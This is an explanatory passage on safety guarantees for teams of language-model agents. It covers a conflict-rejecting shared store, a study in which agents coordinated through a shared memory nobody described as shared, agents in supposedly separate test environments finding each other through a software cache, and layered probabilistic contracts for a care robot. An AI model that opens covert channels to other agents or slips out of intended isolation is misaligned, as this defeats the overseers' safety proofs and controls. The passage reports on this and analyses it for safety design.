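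*S-Bus* (2026) describes a store that instead rejects an agent's update if the data have changed since the agent read them. The researchers exhaustively checked a model with three agents, covering about 20.8 million states. They also found no corrupted data in 884,110 saved updates. The guarantee concerns only the store and the reads it can observe. For example, if one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the store can accept both changes and the program will break.

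Agents may also share more than their designers intended. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation. The agents shared a store, but the prompt described it to each as a place for its own notes, and nothing mentioned other agents. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents found the right answer by reading each other's notes, in 49 of 50 runs and 47 of 50 runs respectively. When each agent had a private store, they never succeeded. In July 2026, agents in supposedly separate test environments similarly found each other through a shared software cache.

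Such a channel can help a team, but it can also invalidate a safety proof. In the two-valve plant, for example, controller 1's private coin toss no longer limits the risk if controller 1 records the result where a hostile controller 2 can read it.

A team cannot rely on an accidental channel either. The prompt in the experiment told agents to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. Removing this instruction cut the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's notes from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50 in both versions.

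### Guarantees without a model or a fixed policy

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) model a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP in order to train it. An agent's observation is a prompt, its action is a response of limited length, and its local history has to fit into its context window. Most of the methods for proving safety do not carry over to such teams, although the definitions carry over easily.

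One obstacle is the number of possible responses and memory states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. A model with fixed settings and a limited context window is in principle a finite-state controller, but a window of 100,000 tokens gives it about 10^500,000 memory states, too many for any computer to check one by one.

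The larger obstacle is modelling the environment. A shield needs no model of the agent's policy, but it does need a list of bad states and the events that lead to them. No such list exists for an agent with a web browser, which can affect systems that nobody has modelled. A shield could still protect a well-understood plant in which the language model can only open or close a valve.

Limits on what any agents can achieve carry over to independently built agents much more easily than guarantees do. Without a message channel or entangled particles, two language models cannot bring the risk in the two-valve plant below 25%, and the generals' problem remains unsolvable however well the generals reason.

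Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed a weaker kind of guarantee for single agents, which relies on measured probabilities. Their example is a care robot that uses a language model to plan its visits to residents. Three layers check the plan at different stages:

- The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot looks at the world. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
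- The operational layer checks whether the current surroundings are ones for which the robot has approval. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract, which states what the layer assumes and how likely it is to deliver what it promises. The promise of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. If the three promises hold with probabilities pU, pO and pF, all three hold together with probability at least

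pU + pO + pF − 2

The lower bound holds whether or not failures are independent. If each probability is 95%, the bound is 85%. The designer can get an exact figure by measuring how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded. If the user layer succeeds in 95% of runs, the operational layer in 98% of those, and the functional layer in 99% of the runs that remain, all three succeed in 95% × 98% × 99%, or about 92%, of runs.

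These probabilities have to come from records of the agent at work, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to estimate them. Each step depends on what the agent has already read and written, so the steps are not independent samples. If the developer replaces the language model, they can keep the structure of the contracts but have to measure all the probabilities again. If several layers use the same model, one fault in it can make those layers fail together.

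The proposal covers only one agent. Bensalem and colleagues point out that none of its layers checks messages from other agents, and that these messages could mislead an agent without containing any openly harmful instruction. They suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person, and they call extending the proposal to several agents the most important unfinished work.

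Checking where messages come from would not be enough for the two-valve plant, because its two controllers can fail without exchanging messages. If their contracts require only that each keep its valve in one position, both can fulfil them and still choose positions that clash. Larger groups have the same problem. If ten agents each fulfil their contracts with probability 99%, all ten do so with probability at least 90%, but this limits the risk of harm only if a separate proof shows that the ten contracts are safe together.
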